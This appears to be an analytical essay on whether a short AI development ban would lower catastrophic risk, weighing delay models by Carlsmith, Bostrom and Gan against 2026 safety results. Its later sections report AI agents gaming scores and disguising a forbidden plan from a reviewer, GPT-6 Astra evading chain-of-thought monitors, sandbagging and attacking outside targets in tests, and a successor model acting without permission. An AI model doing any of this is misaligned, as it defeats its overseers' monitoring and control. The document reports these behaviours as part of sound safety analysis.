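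But people who agree that the problem is hard can still disagree about how long it will take to solve. On one view, limited AI assistants could shorten 10 to 30 years of work to 3 to 10 years. A three-year ban would then be just long enough in the best case and far too short in most others. The dispute therefore depends heavily on whether an AI can do useful alignment research before it becomes dangerous. Developers can partly test this with the systems they already have.

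Yudkowsky and Soares would rather enhance human intelligence and have the smarter people solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it means changing biological brains, because scientists would have to develop the methods, produce the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. Uploading human minds to computers could be faster, but he thinks it is still a long way off, citing an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. AI could also speed up enhancement research, but biological experiments would probably still take longer than building AI researchers. A ban of a few years is therefore far more useful to people who accept Greenblatt's plan than to those who think only enhanced humans can solve alignment.

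### Whether a short ban could become a long one

The sceptical argument also assumes that the ban will be temporary. Yet hurried bans sometimes last, as Germany's nuclear phase-out did, and a short ban on AI could give governments time to agree on a longer one. They could set up an inspectorate, and the public could get used to slower AI progress.

Carlsmith uses a simple game between two countries, known as a stag hunt, to show why mutual restraint might last. Suppose humanity has a 50 percent chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, a 60 percent chance if your rival does, and a 10 percent chance if both go slowly. Racing lowers the risk from 60 percent to 50 if your rival is already racing, but raises it from 10 percent to 50 if your rival is holding back. Each country therefore has reason to copy the other, and a ban that persuaded both to stop might leave neither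 with a good reason to restart.

Carlsmith chose these figures for illustration, and they depend on both governments understanding the danger. A leader who thinks the risk is negligible might race whatever the other side does. The 10 percent figure also holds only if going slowly eventually makes AI much safer, which a sceptic doubts. If mutual restraint still ended in a 50 percent chance of extinction, neither country would gain safety by holding back, and each would be tempted to take the lead.

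A short ban could also make a longer one less likely. Some voters might take its end to mean that the danger had passed, or decide after a few quiet months that the danger had never been real. Yudkowsky worried about false reassurance, writing that people who respond to the danger by suggesting that nobody should build such systems deserve to hear how bad the situation is, not that six months will fix it. The effect would probably depend on what governments said when they introduced the ban. If they presented it as the first stage of a longer programme, they would at least have to explain why they were ending it.

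### When there is little risk to remove

People who think advanced AI is fairly safe also expect little benefit from delay, but because they see little risk to reduce. If the risk is only 2 percent, no delay can lower it by more than 2 percentage points. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), published through the automation company Mechanize, disputes Yudkowsky and Soares's case for near-certain extinction.

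Others fall between these camps. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's description of a view that puts the risk of an AI takeover at perhaps 1 to 40 percent and favours many measures that each help a little. The next table applies the earlier formula to an example of each position. The risk that remains after alignment is solved is set at 5 percent in the first two rows and zero in the last.

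| Position | Risk if alignment is unsolved | How long a solution takes | Fall in risk from a three-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 95% | At least 30 years | None |
| Intermediate | 40% | 10 years on average | 9 points |
| Optimistic | 2% | 10 years on average | 0.5 points |

The pessimist and the optimist disagree by 93 points about the danger but by only half a point about what a three-year delay would achieve. Yet the pessimist concludes that a ban must last until researchers solve alignment, however long that takes, while the optimist sees no need for a ban.

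The intermediate figure depends heavily on an average wait of ten years, and some people with moderate views expect much less from delay. One commenter on Soares's post guesses that each doubling of the time between understanding roughly how to build AGI and reaching strong superintelligence could be worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the future. If that period would otherwise last three years, extending it by three more would double it and add at most 1 percent.

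Pessimists who put the risk at 95 percent and optimists who put it at 2 percent agree that delay is worthless, but they can't both be right about the risk, so their agreement is weak evidence. Someone unsure which of them is right should also consider that both might be wrong. A person who gave each extreme position in the table a 40 percent chance, and the intermediate one 20 percent, would expect a three-year delay to lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, with almost all of the reduction coming from the intermediate case. That is roughly 0.7 points a year, which would satisfy Carlsmith's test for someone concerned mainly with humanity's long-term survival.

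## What mathematical models say about delay and catastrophe

Carlsmith's test compares the benefit of a year's delay with what is lost by waiting. Researchers have built the same comparison into models that also indicate how long a delay should last and when it should begin. These models require guesses about how dangerous AI is and how fast safety research advances, so their results are only as good as those guesses. But the models still show which assumptions would make a short ban valuable, useless or harmful.

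### When waiting stops paying

In the simplest model, the chance that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe (P) falls by a constant proportion each year as safety research advances. Meanwhile, background risk (m) builds up until a safe superintelligence puts an end to it. If superintelligence arrives after t years, then:

chance of a good outcome = e^(−m × t) × (1 − P)

Waiting a little longer lowers the risk from AI at a rate of s × P, where s is the speed of safety progress. The cost of waiting is m × (1 − P), since a background disaster takes away a good outcome only if the AI would have turned out to be safe. Waiting stops paying when the two are equal:

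s × P = m × (1 − P), or P ÷ (1 − P) = m ÷ s

Suppose P starts at 30 percent and s is 0.2 a year, which means that research removes about 18 percent of the remaining risk each year. If background risk is 0.1 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile until P falls to 0.5 percent, which takes about 20 years. If it is 2.5 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile only until P falls to 11 percent, which takes about 5 years. The table shows the chance of a good outcome in each case.

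| Years of delay | Background risk of 0.1% a year | Background risk of 2.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 75% | 74% |
| 3 | 83% | 77% |
| 5 | 89% | 79% |
| 10 | 95% | 75% |
| 20 | 97% | 60% |

A delay of one to five years helps in both columns. A 20-year delay is close to ideal in the left-hand column but worse than no delay in the right-hand one.

The sceptical argument about short bans amounts to a claim about s. If safety research achieved nothing during a ban, s would be zero and waiting would only add background risk. But even slow progress can justify some delay. With P at 30 percent, waiting is worthwhile if s is above 0.23 percent a year in the left-hand column, or above 5.8 percent in the right-hand one.

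The stopping point also depends on who decides. A government that thought it had a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year would want to go ahead once P fell to about 5 percent, even if humanity would do better to wait until P fell to 0.5 percent. If such a government could end a ban on its own, it would probably do so too early.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) assumes that risk falls by a constant amount each year, rather than a constant proportion. Its author guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. At that rate, solving the alignment problem would take about 50 years. Progress might slow as researchers use up the easier ideas, or speed up as more people join the field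 and experiments use AI systems closer to the ones that pose the risk. The author guesses that these effects roughly cancel out, leaving a steady rate.

A three-year delay would then lower the risk from AI by 3 percentage points, or one point a year. The author compares this gain with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of other dangers in *The Precipice*. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe per century at about one in 10,000 from natural causes and about one in 1,000 from nuclear war. Adding climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics brings the total to only two or three thousandths of a percent a year, hundreds of times less than the reduction in AI risk from each year of delay.

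The stronger case against delay concerns technologies that do not exist yet, such as forms of synthetic biology that would let almost anyone cause a disaster. If these technologies added more than about one percentage point of existential risk each year, the author would favour building superintelligence sooner. A ban on AI would then need to come with controls on other dangerous research.

### What a delay costs people now alive

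The 2.5 percent figure comes from counting only people who are already alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom asks when these people should want superintelligence to arrive, given that they may die of something else first. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, which corresponds to a one in 40, or 2.5 percent, chance of dying each year.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom thinks a safe superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing, so he compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. If everybody had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live for about 1,400 years on average. Compared with never building superintelligence, launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as:

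(1 − chance that AI kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. That limit depends on a very large medical benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Much lower risks justify a delay when people can wait for a safer system. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for different starting risks and rates of safety progress.

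| Yearly fall in AI risk | 5% risk at start | 20% risk at start | 50% risk at start | 80% risk at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

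Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour a short delay. If the starting risk is 50 percent and research removes 90 percent of the remaining risk each year, nearly all of it is gone within two years, and waiting longer gains little. If research removes only 1 percent a year, a year's delay lowers the risk by half a percentage point. But 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the loss of 1.25 points outweighs the gain. The longest delays are justified at intermediate rates of progress, when research takes years to reduce the risk but each year's reduction still outweighs the deaths.

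Launching at the best date on this view may still be very dangerous. One version of the model accounts for a better quality of life after superintelligence, a preference for earlier benefits and some aversion to risk. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 percent and safety progress cuts the remaining risk by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch in this version is after 8.4 years, when the risk is still nearly 21 percent.

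Some of the results are also very sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. With a 50 percent risk of catastrophe and safety progress of 1 percent a year, the best choice in the basic model is no delay. If people discount future years by 3 percent annually, centuries of extra life lose most of their value and the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is again no delay. When safety progress is fast, the same changes alter the best delay by only months.

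Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5 percent probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay, because the actual rate is closer to Carlsmith's 0.75 percent. A constant rate of 2.5 percent gives the right average lifespan, but most people now alive are not close to death, and a two-year ban affects only those who die during those two years. At a death rate of 0.75 percent, even progress of 1 percent a year would justify some delay if the starting risk were 50 percent. The death rate would rise during a ban that lasted decades, as today's population grew older.

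People of different ages would also prefer different launch dates. In the simple model with a 30 percent starting risk and s at 0.2, somebody with ten years left to live would prefer no delay, while somebody with 60 years left would wait nearly seven years. Bostrom adds that people who are ill, poor or unhappy have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gave them priority would favour a shorter delay.

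### If future generations count

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out people not yet born. In an opening note, he explains that he had planned to work out which date would minimise existential risk, but set this aside to keep the paper from growing even longer. He also cites his 2003 work, which found that even very long delays could in theory be best for humanity if they made extinction less likely.

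With a starting risk of 30 percent and s at 0.2, the simple formula gives a best delay of about five years for people who count only their own survival. For someone who cares about humanity's long-term future and puts background risk at 0.1 percent a year, the best delay is about 20 years. If background risk were only about 0.003 percent a year, as Ord's figures for war and natural disasters imply, it would be about 38 years.

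One argument for counting only present people is that nobody is harmed by never being born, while someone who dies of cancer during a ban might have lived for centuries without the ban. People alive now may also have a stronger claim on their own governments than people who might live in a thousand years.

An uncomfortable implication of this view is that extinction is no worse than the deaths of about eight billion people, regardless of how many generations would have followed. The policy it favors can also change over time, because a child born in the third year of a ban did not count when the ban began but has perhaps 80 years to lose when governments decide whether to end it. Many adults also care more about their grandchildren's future than about gaining extra centuries for themselves. Bostrom replies that younger people care about their parents and grandparents too, so these attachments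 may roughly cancel out.

When safety progress is slow, the value of a ban lasting a few years depends most on whose interests count. At s = 0.2, a five-year delay is worthwhile whether or not future people are counted. If s were only 0.03, someone who counted only present people would want no delay, while someone who also counted future people and assumed a background risk of 0.1 percent would wait about 74 years.

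Concern for future generations does not always favour delay, either. Bostrom describes a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which societies spend more on safety as they become richer. Faster growth can then shorten the most dangerous period and improve humanity's long-run chances, even if it raises the risk in the near term.

### Danger that builds up during a pause

In Bostrom's basic model, the only downside of waiting is that people die of other causes in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) adds the danger from AI systems that already exist. Its model covers the 18 months from automated software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts, which the AI Futures Project calls the takeoff period. Gan's work on agreements between two countries covers the same 18 months.

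At any moment, the danger is:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Gan measures state hazard per month and step hazard per unit of progress. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. Increasing safety knowledge by 0.69 halves the danger of the current model and every later one.

Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which leaves the total step hazard unchanged but increases the total state hazard. Delay therefore lowers the overall risk only if what people learn from it outweighs the extra exposure. Gan considers a rule that would limit computing power for capability research and stretch the takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieved nothing, this rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

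The AI Futures Project judged that the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed and that strict safety rules could cut it to about 40 percent. Gan starts from these estimates and treats the rules as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. Gan calculates that each month of safety research at the usual level must remove 8.3 percent of all later danger for the pause to reduce the risk that much.

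The value of a month's pause then depends on how fast researchers learn, how much danger lies ahead and how dangerous the current model is:

value of a month = learning rate × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still

At the start, the hazard still ahead is 1.386, the total that corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The first system of the takeoff period is not very dangerous, so standing still costs only about 0.002 a month:

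0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117

A full month's pause reduces the total hazard by slightly less than this, about 0.112, because each addition to safety knowledge leaves less danger for the next one to remove. That brings the total hazard to 1.274 and lowers the chance of catastrophe (1 − e^(−total hazard)) from 75 percent to 72 percent.

The next table applies Gan's equations to different pauses at the start. It assumes that developers then resume at the same pace as before.

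| During the pause | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns anything about safety | 75% | 75% | 76% |
| All computing power serves customers | 74% | 66% | 57% |
| Safety research continues as usual | 72% | 57% | 40% |
| Capability research's computing power goes to safety | 68% | 37% | 15% |

How developers use the pause matters as much as how long it lasts. Six months with the extra computing power devoted to safety reduce the risk slightly more than a year of ordinary safety research. A pause is least useful when all computing power goes to customers, because dedicated safety research stops too. Gan assumes that developers would still learn at half the usual rate, for example by studying the models their customers use. A panic-driven ban that closed laboratories without exempting safety work could also lose much of that learning, leaving the risk close to the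 figure in the top row.

At full speed, laboratories in the model use 50 percent of their computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. Moving the capability share to safety gives safety researchers 11 times as much computing power, but they learn only 2.16 times as fast, because half of their usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns to it. Gan assumes both features rather than deriving them from data.

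Overhang can lower risk in this model because a laboratory that resumes at a higher speed spends less time with each dangerous system. A 12-month pause at the start could then lower the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learned anything about safety. A pause that began after month 12.8 would raise the risk, because the system in use during the pause would already be too dangerous.

Gan acknowledges that this benefit depends on step hazard growing no faster than the speed of progress. People who worry about overhang usually expect it to grow faster, since developers in a hurry have less time to notice that something is wrong. If doubling the speed more than doubled the hazard, the rapid restart could add risk.

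### Early months or late months

In Gan's example, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of the takeoff period, when progress is fastest and the systems are most capable. Even so, under the benchmark, in which developers resume exactly where they left off and at the same pace, a month's pause is worth more early than late. Knowledge gained early reduces the danger throughout the rest of the takeoff, and the system in use during an early pause is still fairly safe.

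The value of a one-month pause falls steadily over the period. With ordinary safety research, a short pause raises the chance of catastrophe after month 15.9. That point comes at month 16.7 if the extra computing power goes to safety, and at month 14.8 if everything goes to customers. By the end of the period, a one-month pause would itself carry about a 44 percent chance of catastrophe, and what was learned during it could do little good because little danger would remain ahead.

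These pauses leave the latest model in use. A government that ordered it switched off would avoid much of the state hazard, provided people could still switch it off. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, because an expert-level AI that remained under control could help align its successors. If the danger continued, knowledge gained in the final months would reduce risk for longer, so a late pause would be more useful.

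Bostrom favours a late pause. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a finished AGI, because they could test how it fails and use its abilities to help with the work. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and research removes 5 percent of the risk a year until then. Once the system exists but before developers release it widely, the rate rises to 70 percent a year for about four months, then falls to 25 percent for a year. It then returns to 5 percent for five years and drops to 2 percent after that.

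The risk starts at 50 percent and falls to 39 percent over the five years before AGI. A 1.3-year pause when AGI arrives then lowers it to 20 percent, a fall of nearly 19 points. A ban that added the same 1.3 years before AGI would lower the final risk by only about 1 point, from 20 percent to 19. On these assumptions, a ban years before AGI uses political support to gain time when extra time reduces risk least.

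Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers could choose, he would often have them reach AGI sooner and then pause before full deployment. In the same scenario, they would skip the five-year wait and pause for 1.3 years. This requires the later burst of safety progress to be just as large without five years of earlier research. It also requires developers to pause just when a working AGI would be most valuable to them.

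The AI Futures Project's Plan A also puts its main pause late. The five-year halt begins roughly where Gan's takeoff period ends, which is the worst possible time under the benchmark. But Plan A also slows progress before then, so researchers would reach the pause with much more safety knowledge, and the system they had by then might be far less dangerous.

Gan and Bostrom disagree partly because they count different periods as early. Gan's model starts when AI can already automate software engineering. Safety research at that point removes 8.3 percent of the danger a month, or about 64 percent a year, which is close to the 70 percent that Bostrom expects only after AGI arrives. An early pause in Gan's model may therefore fall near the period when Bostrom wants one. Neither model gives much reason to think a ban well before then would be the best use of a limited number of months.

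The rest of the disagreement is about whether developers could hold a very advanced system safely while they studied it. Bostrom's basic model assumes the system is harmless until launch, so studying it is very productive and the only harm from waiting is that people keep dying of ordinary causes. He allows that AI close to AGI might make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to build biological weapons. In that case, the best pauses in his model are shorter. In Gan's model, the same system could escape control at any time.

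Gan tests two reasons for waiting. Safety research might become three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period, and half of what researchers learned at the start might no longer apply to the final systems. The table shows how these assumptions affect the results of a 12-month pause that moves computing power to safety.

| Productivity of safety research | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk from starting at once | Fall in risk from the best start |
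|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Triples | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Tripled productivity does not by itself justify waiting to start the pause. Combined with the loss of early knowledge, it moves the best start to month 9.2, but waiting until then improves the result by only 3 points. If the takeoff lasts 36 months, the best start moves to month 26 and the gain rises to about 6 points. In all these cases, pausing improves the result far more than timing the pause perfectly does, provided that safety research continues throughout.

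A much larger increase in productivity would favour Bostrom's late pause. The jump from 5 percent a year to 70 percent multiplies s, the speed of safety research in the formula, by about 23. The timing dispute may depend more on whether the true increase is closer to threefold or twentyfold than on anything else in either model.

### Fixed end dates and safety tests

A hurried law is likely to fix the length of a ban in advance, although the best length depends on what researchers discover. Bostrom adds safety tests to his model to see how much this matters. Decision-makers start out believing that the system's risk of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 percent to 99 percent. They run a new test each time safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk, and the system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk.

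The tests are crude, but decision-makers do better when they can act on the results, because they can launch safe systems sooner and hold back those that keep failing for longer. In the scenario with AGI five years away, they would wait 1.3 years without tests and launch at an average risk of 20.2 percent. With tests, they would wait 3.2 years on average and launch at 17.3 percent. In another scenario, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raise the average risk.

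A ban could have the same flexibility if the law specified which test results would end or extend it. This would help only if the tests measured actual safety. Under this policy, a deceptive system that passed every test would be released early, and Bostrom's model does not include such systems.

### How productive safety research would have to be

Gan also considers a regulator who promises that the combined hazard from three leading companies will never exceed about 5 percent a month and that no stage of AI development will arrive more than 12 months late. The limit on delay reflects the worry that a rival might overtake.

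Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be about 57 times the permitted level, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take 17. The regulator has 30 months, the usual 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the reduction would take 34 months, and no policy could meet the limits on both hazard and delay.

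By the same arithmetic, a longer ban of three years would allow 54 months in total. That could be enough only if research was at least about a third as productive as Gan assumes, and this minimum ignores the computing power developers would need to build the final system. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the work would take nearly six years. If alignment is that hard, the final system would probably still be well above the limit when a three-year ban ended.

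The paper's most cautious plan spends a full year on safety before development resumes. Chips accumulate during that year, so developers can then match the original pace of progress with an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. Both promises hold if research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes, and at 69 percent the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. But customers would get no AI services for 30 months, which few governments could defend for long.

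A strict limit on danger can also backfire if safety research is weak. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, Gan's version of the limit delays development by as much as 52 months and raises the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. Developers stay below the monthly limit, but they spend so much longer with dangerous systems that the total risk increases.

All these numbers depend on judgements. The 75 percent baseline risk, the 40 percent risk under safety rules and the 18-month takeoff period come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan says the results are not estimates. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would cut the risk to 40 percent, so that calculation does not independently support the 40 percent figure.

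An early one-month pause lowers the risk much less under other starting assumptions. With the same research productivity but a baseline risk of 25 percent, it lowers the risk by about 1.8 percentage points instead of 3. With a baseline of 10 percent, the reduction is 0.8 points. If the baseline stays at 75 percent but research is only a quarter as productive, the reduction is 0.7 points. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, and thinks better evidence on this would be more useful to a regulator than anything else.

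## What safety research has achieved with the time it had

Every model of delay relies on a guess about how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Researchers have instead measured how quickly they can correct a particular fault in a particular AI system. In 2026, AI agents quickly did some of this work themselves.

### Ten faults, two days each

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of AI agents ten faults to correct. These included deception, in which a model under pressure states something it knows to be false; sycophancy, in which it abandons a true answer to agree with the user; and jailbreaks, in which it obeys a disguised harmful request.

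For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair a small, freely available model. Each agent read earlier research and its teammates' results, wrote up a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and submitted it for scoring. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours. The rules barred agents from using the test questions or copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

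They scored each method by how far it moved the model towards a perfect result:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that rose from 60 to 90 out of 100 would have closed three quarters of the gap to 100. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results using a geometric mean, so a method that left even one test unimproved scored zero.

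Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up when an auditing tool called Petri tested the repaired models in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

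For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience proposed methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, which took them 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while the human proposals closed an average of 20 percent. The best human proposal came much closer to the agents' result.

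The people submitted one idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents learned from roughly 150 scored attempts per fault, and the best of 150 attempts will owe something to luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison. The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, not counting the chips that trained the models. Eight hours of one human researcher's time cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

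The agents relied heavily on what people had already discovered. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same published technique. When the researchers removed the initial literature review, the share of the gap closed fell from 29 to 21 percent, though they ran each version only once. So far, agents seem better at supplying labour than new ideas, but alignment research is short of labour. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study in which agents outperformed people, Wen, Qiu and colleagues described alignment as "bottlenecked by human researchers", with far more promising directions than people to pursue them.

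If agents can repair a known fault in two days, they will repair it with or without a ban. A ban would help more with research that extra labour can't speed up. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will appear only when an AI has been working on its own for days. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

In the study, each agent tried around 30 methods in 48 hours, or about one every hour and a half. If each trial took three days, 30 in a row would take three months. A one-year freeze would allow four such searches, one after another, without a new generation of models arriving partway through. That is a fair argument for even a short ban, but it applies only to faults that somebody already knows how to test for.

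### Why repairing known faults is not enough

The study has a bolder title on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. "Well-characterized" describes the result better, because the agents could improve only what a test could measure. Some dangerous failures have no test, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. Others may arise from how people combine models. Anthropic researchers found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

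Most of the experiments also had a strong model repairing a much weaker one, which is the reverse of the problem that superintelligence poses. Chen and colleagues ran one test in the harder direction, asking Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Its best solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

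This is impressive, but the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year. The same audit guided Sonnet 5's search and supplied the final score, so the score may overstate the improvement. The researchers also did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is how developers make models more capable.

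*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how a long chain of such small steps towards superintelligence, with each model aligning the next, could fail even if no AI sabotaged it. Much alignment research consists of tasks whose results are hard to check. An AI could produce convincing work containing a serious mistake that people and other AIs might miss. This could be worse than finding no solution, because researchers who didn't know they had failed might tell a government that it could safely end its ban.

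The agents in the August study also cheated occasionally. An automated monitor found 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In most of them, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer, for example by disguising a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such intentions in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

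### Better behaviour, less readable reasoning

OpenAI found signs of that problem within weeks. Current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and developers use automated monitors to read it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with Astra, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the table gives some of the results.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
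|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious violations flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Showed awareness of a possible test during those coding tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra behaved much better on the first four measures. OpenAI wrote the first two tests after it had finished training the model, so Astra could not have learned their answers in training. This is good evidence that developers can improve behaviour from one generation to the next.

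But OpenAI also reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from Astra's chain of thought. Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating, and it can do much more without writing any reasoning. In one test, Astra shortened its reasoning after learning only that a monitor was present, and it occasionally escaped detection as a result. When testers told it to underperform, it could do so without alerting monitors built to detect this. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Most of the worrying results also come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors.

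OpenAI does not yet know why this happened. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Astra scored 60.9 percent on controlling its own written reasoning, up from 16.1 percent for Sol. An earlier OpenAI study had found that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, which the company took as a reassuring sign for monitoring. Safety findings can evidently go out of date when a new model arrives. Researchers had some warning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* recounts that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

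A model that behaves better than its predecessor can still commit more unnoticed violations if monitoring gets weaker. Suppose one model commits 100 serious violations and its monitor catches 90 percent of them, so 10 go unnoticed. If the next model commits only 50 but the monitor catches 70 percent, 15 go unnoticed.

As models become more aware of tests, their good results become harder to trust. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in its reasoning in 41 percent of samples, compared with 28 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo had only three days with the model and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, goes further and treats some of Astra's apparent improvements as warning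 signs.

OpenAI's best reply is that Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol on tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. This is less reassuring because Astra is also better at keeping things out of its written reasoning, so it may have recognized some tests without mentioning them.

Some outside tests caught bad behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment that looked as if it had accidentally been given internet access. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, but in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The institute could not tell how far any suspicion that the environment was simulated contributed to Astra's behaviour.

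GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because of deception and overreach, was also a step backwards in behaviour. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, but sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. OpenAI has published no figures comparable to those for Astra. The two problems may be connected, because training a model to persist through obstacles can also teach it to exceed its limits. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the right balance is still difficult to find.

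Safety research had mixed results in 2026. From Sol to Astra, developers improved behaviour while oversight became harder, and the next model lost some of the improvement in behaviour. These results can't be converted into the yearly fall in catastrophic risk that the models of delay require. They do suggest that assuming a steady fall is too simple, since a new model can lose some of what researchers achieved with the last one.

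A pause might fairly quickly help developers keep AI reasoning readable. Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times and so can do more of its thinking without writing it down. OpenAI is quite confident that this design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The experts interviewed for Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried more that competitors would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. Companies could plausibly agree on one in months, and agreement would be easier during a pause, when nobody was gaining an advantage by ignoring the standard.

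### Whether research can advance on frozen models

Some opponents of a pause think it would deprive safety researchers of the systems they need to study. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made this case in 2023 in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She argued that alignment depends on feedback because nobody gets a complex system right the first time. Researchers have to watch a model misbehave, try a correction and check the result. A pause would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well.

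Belrose pointed out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and the occasional toy experiment. She thought this work had achieved very little and had spread several misleading ideas. MIRI, which led much of it, later admitted that its efforts had failed. She expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false theories would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

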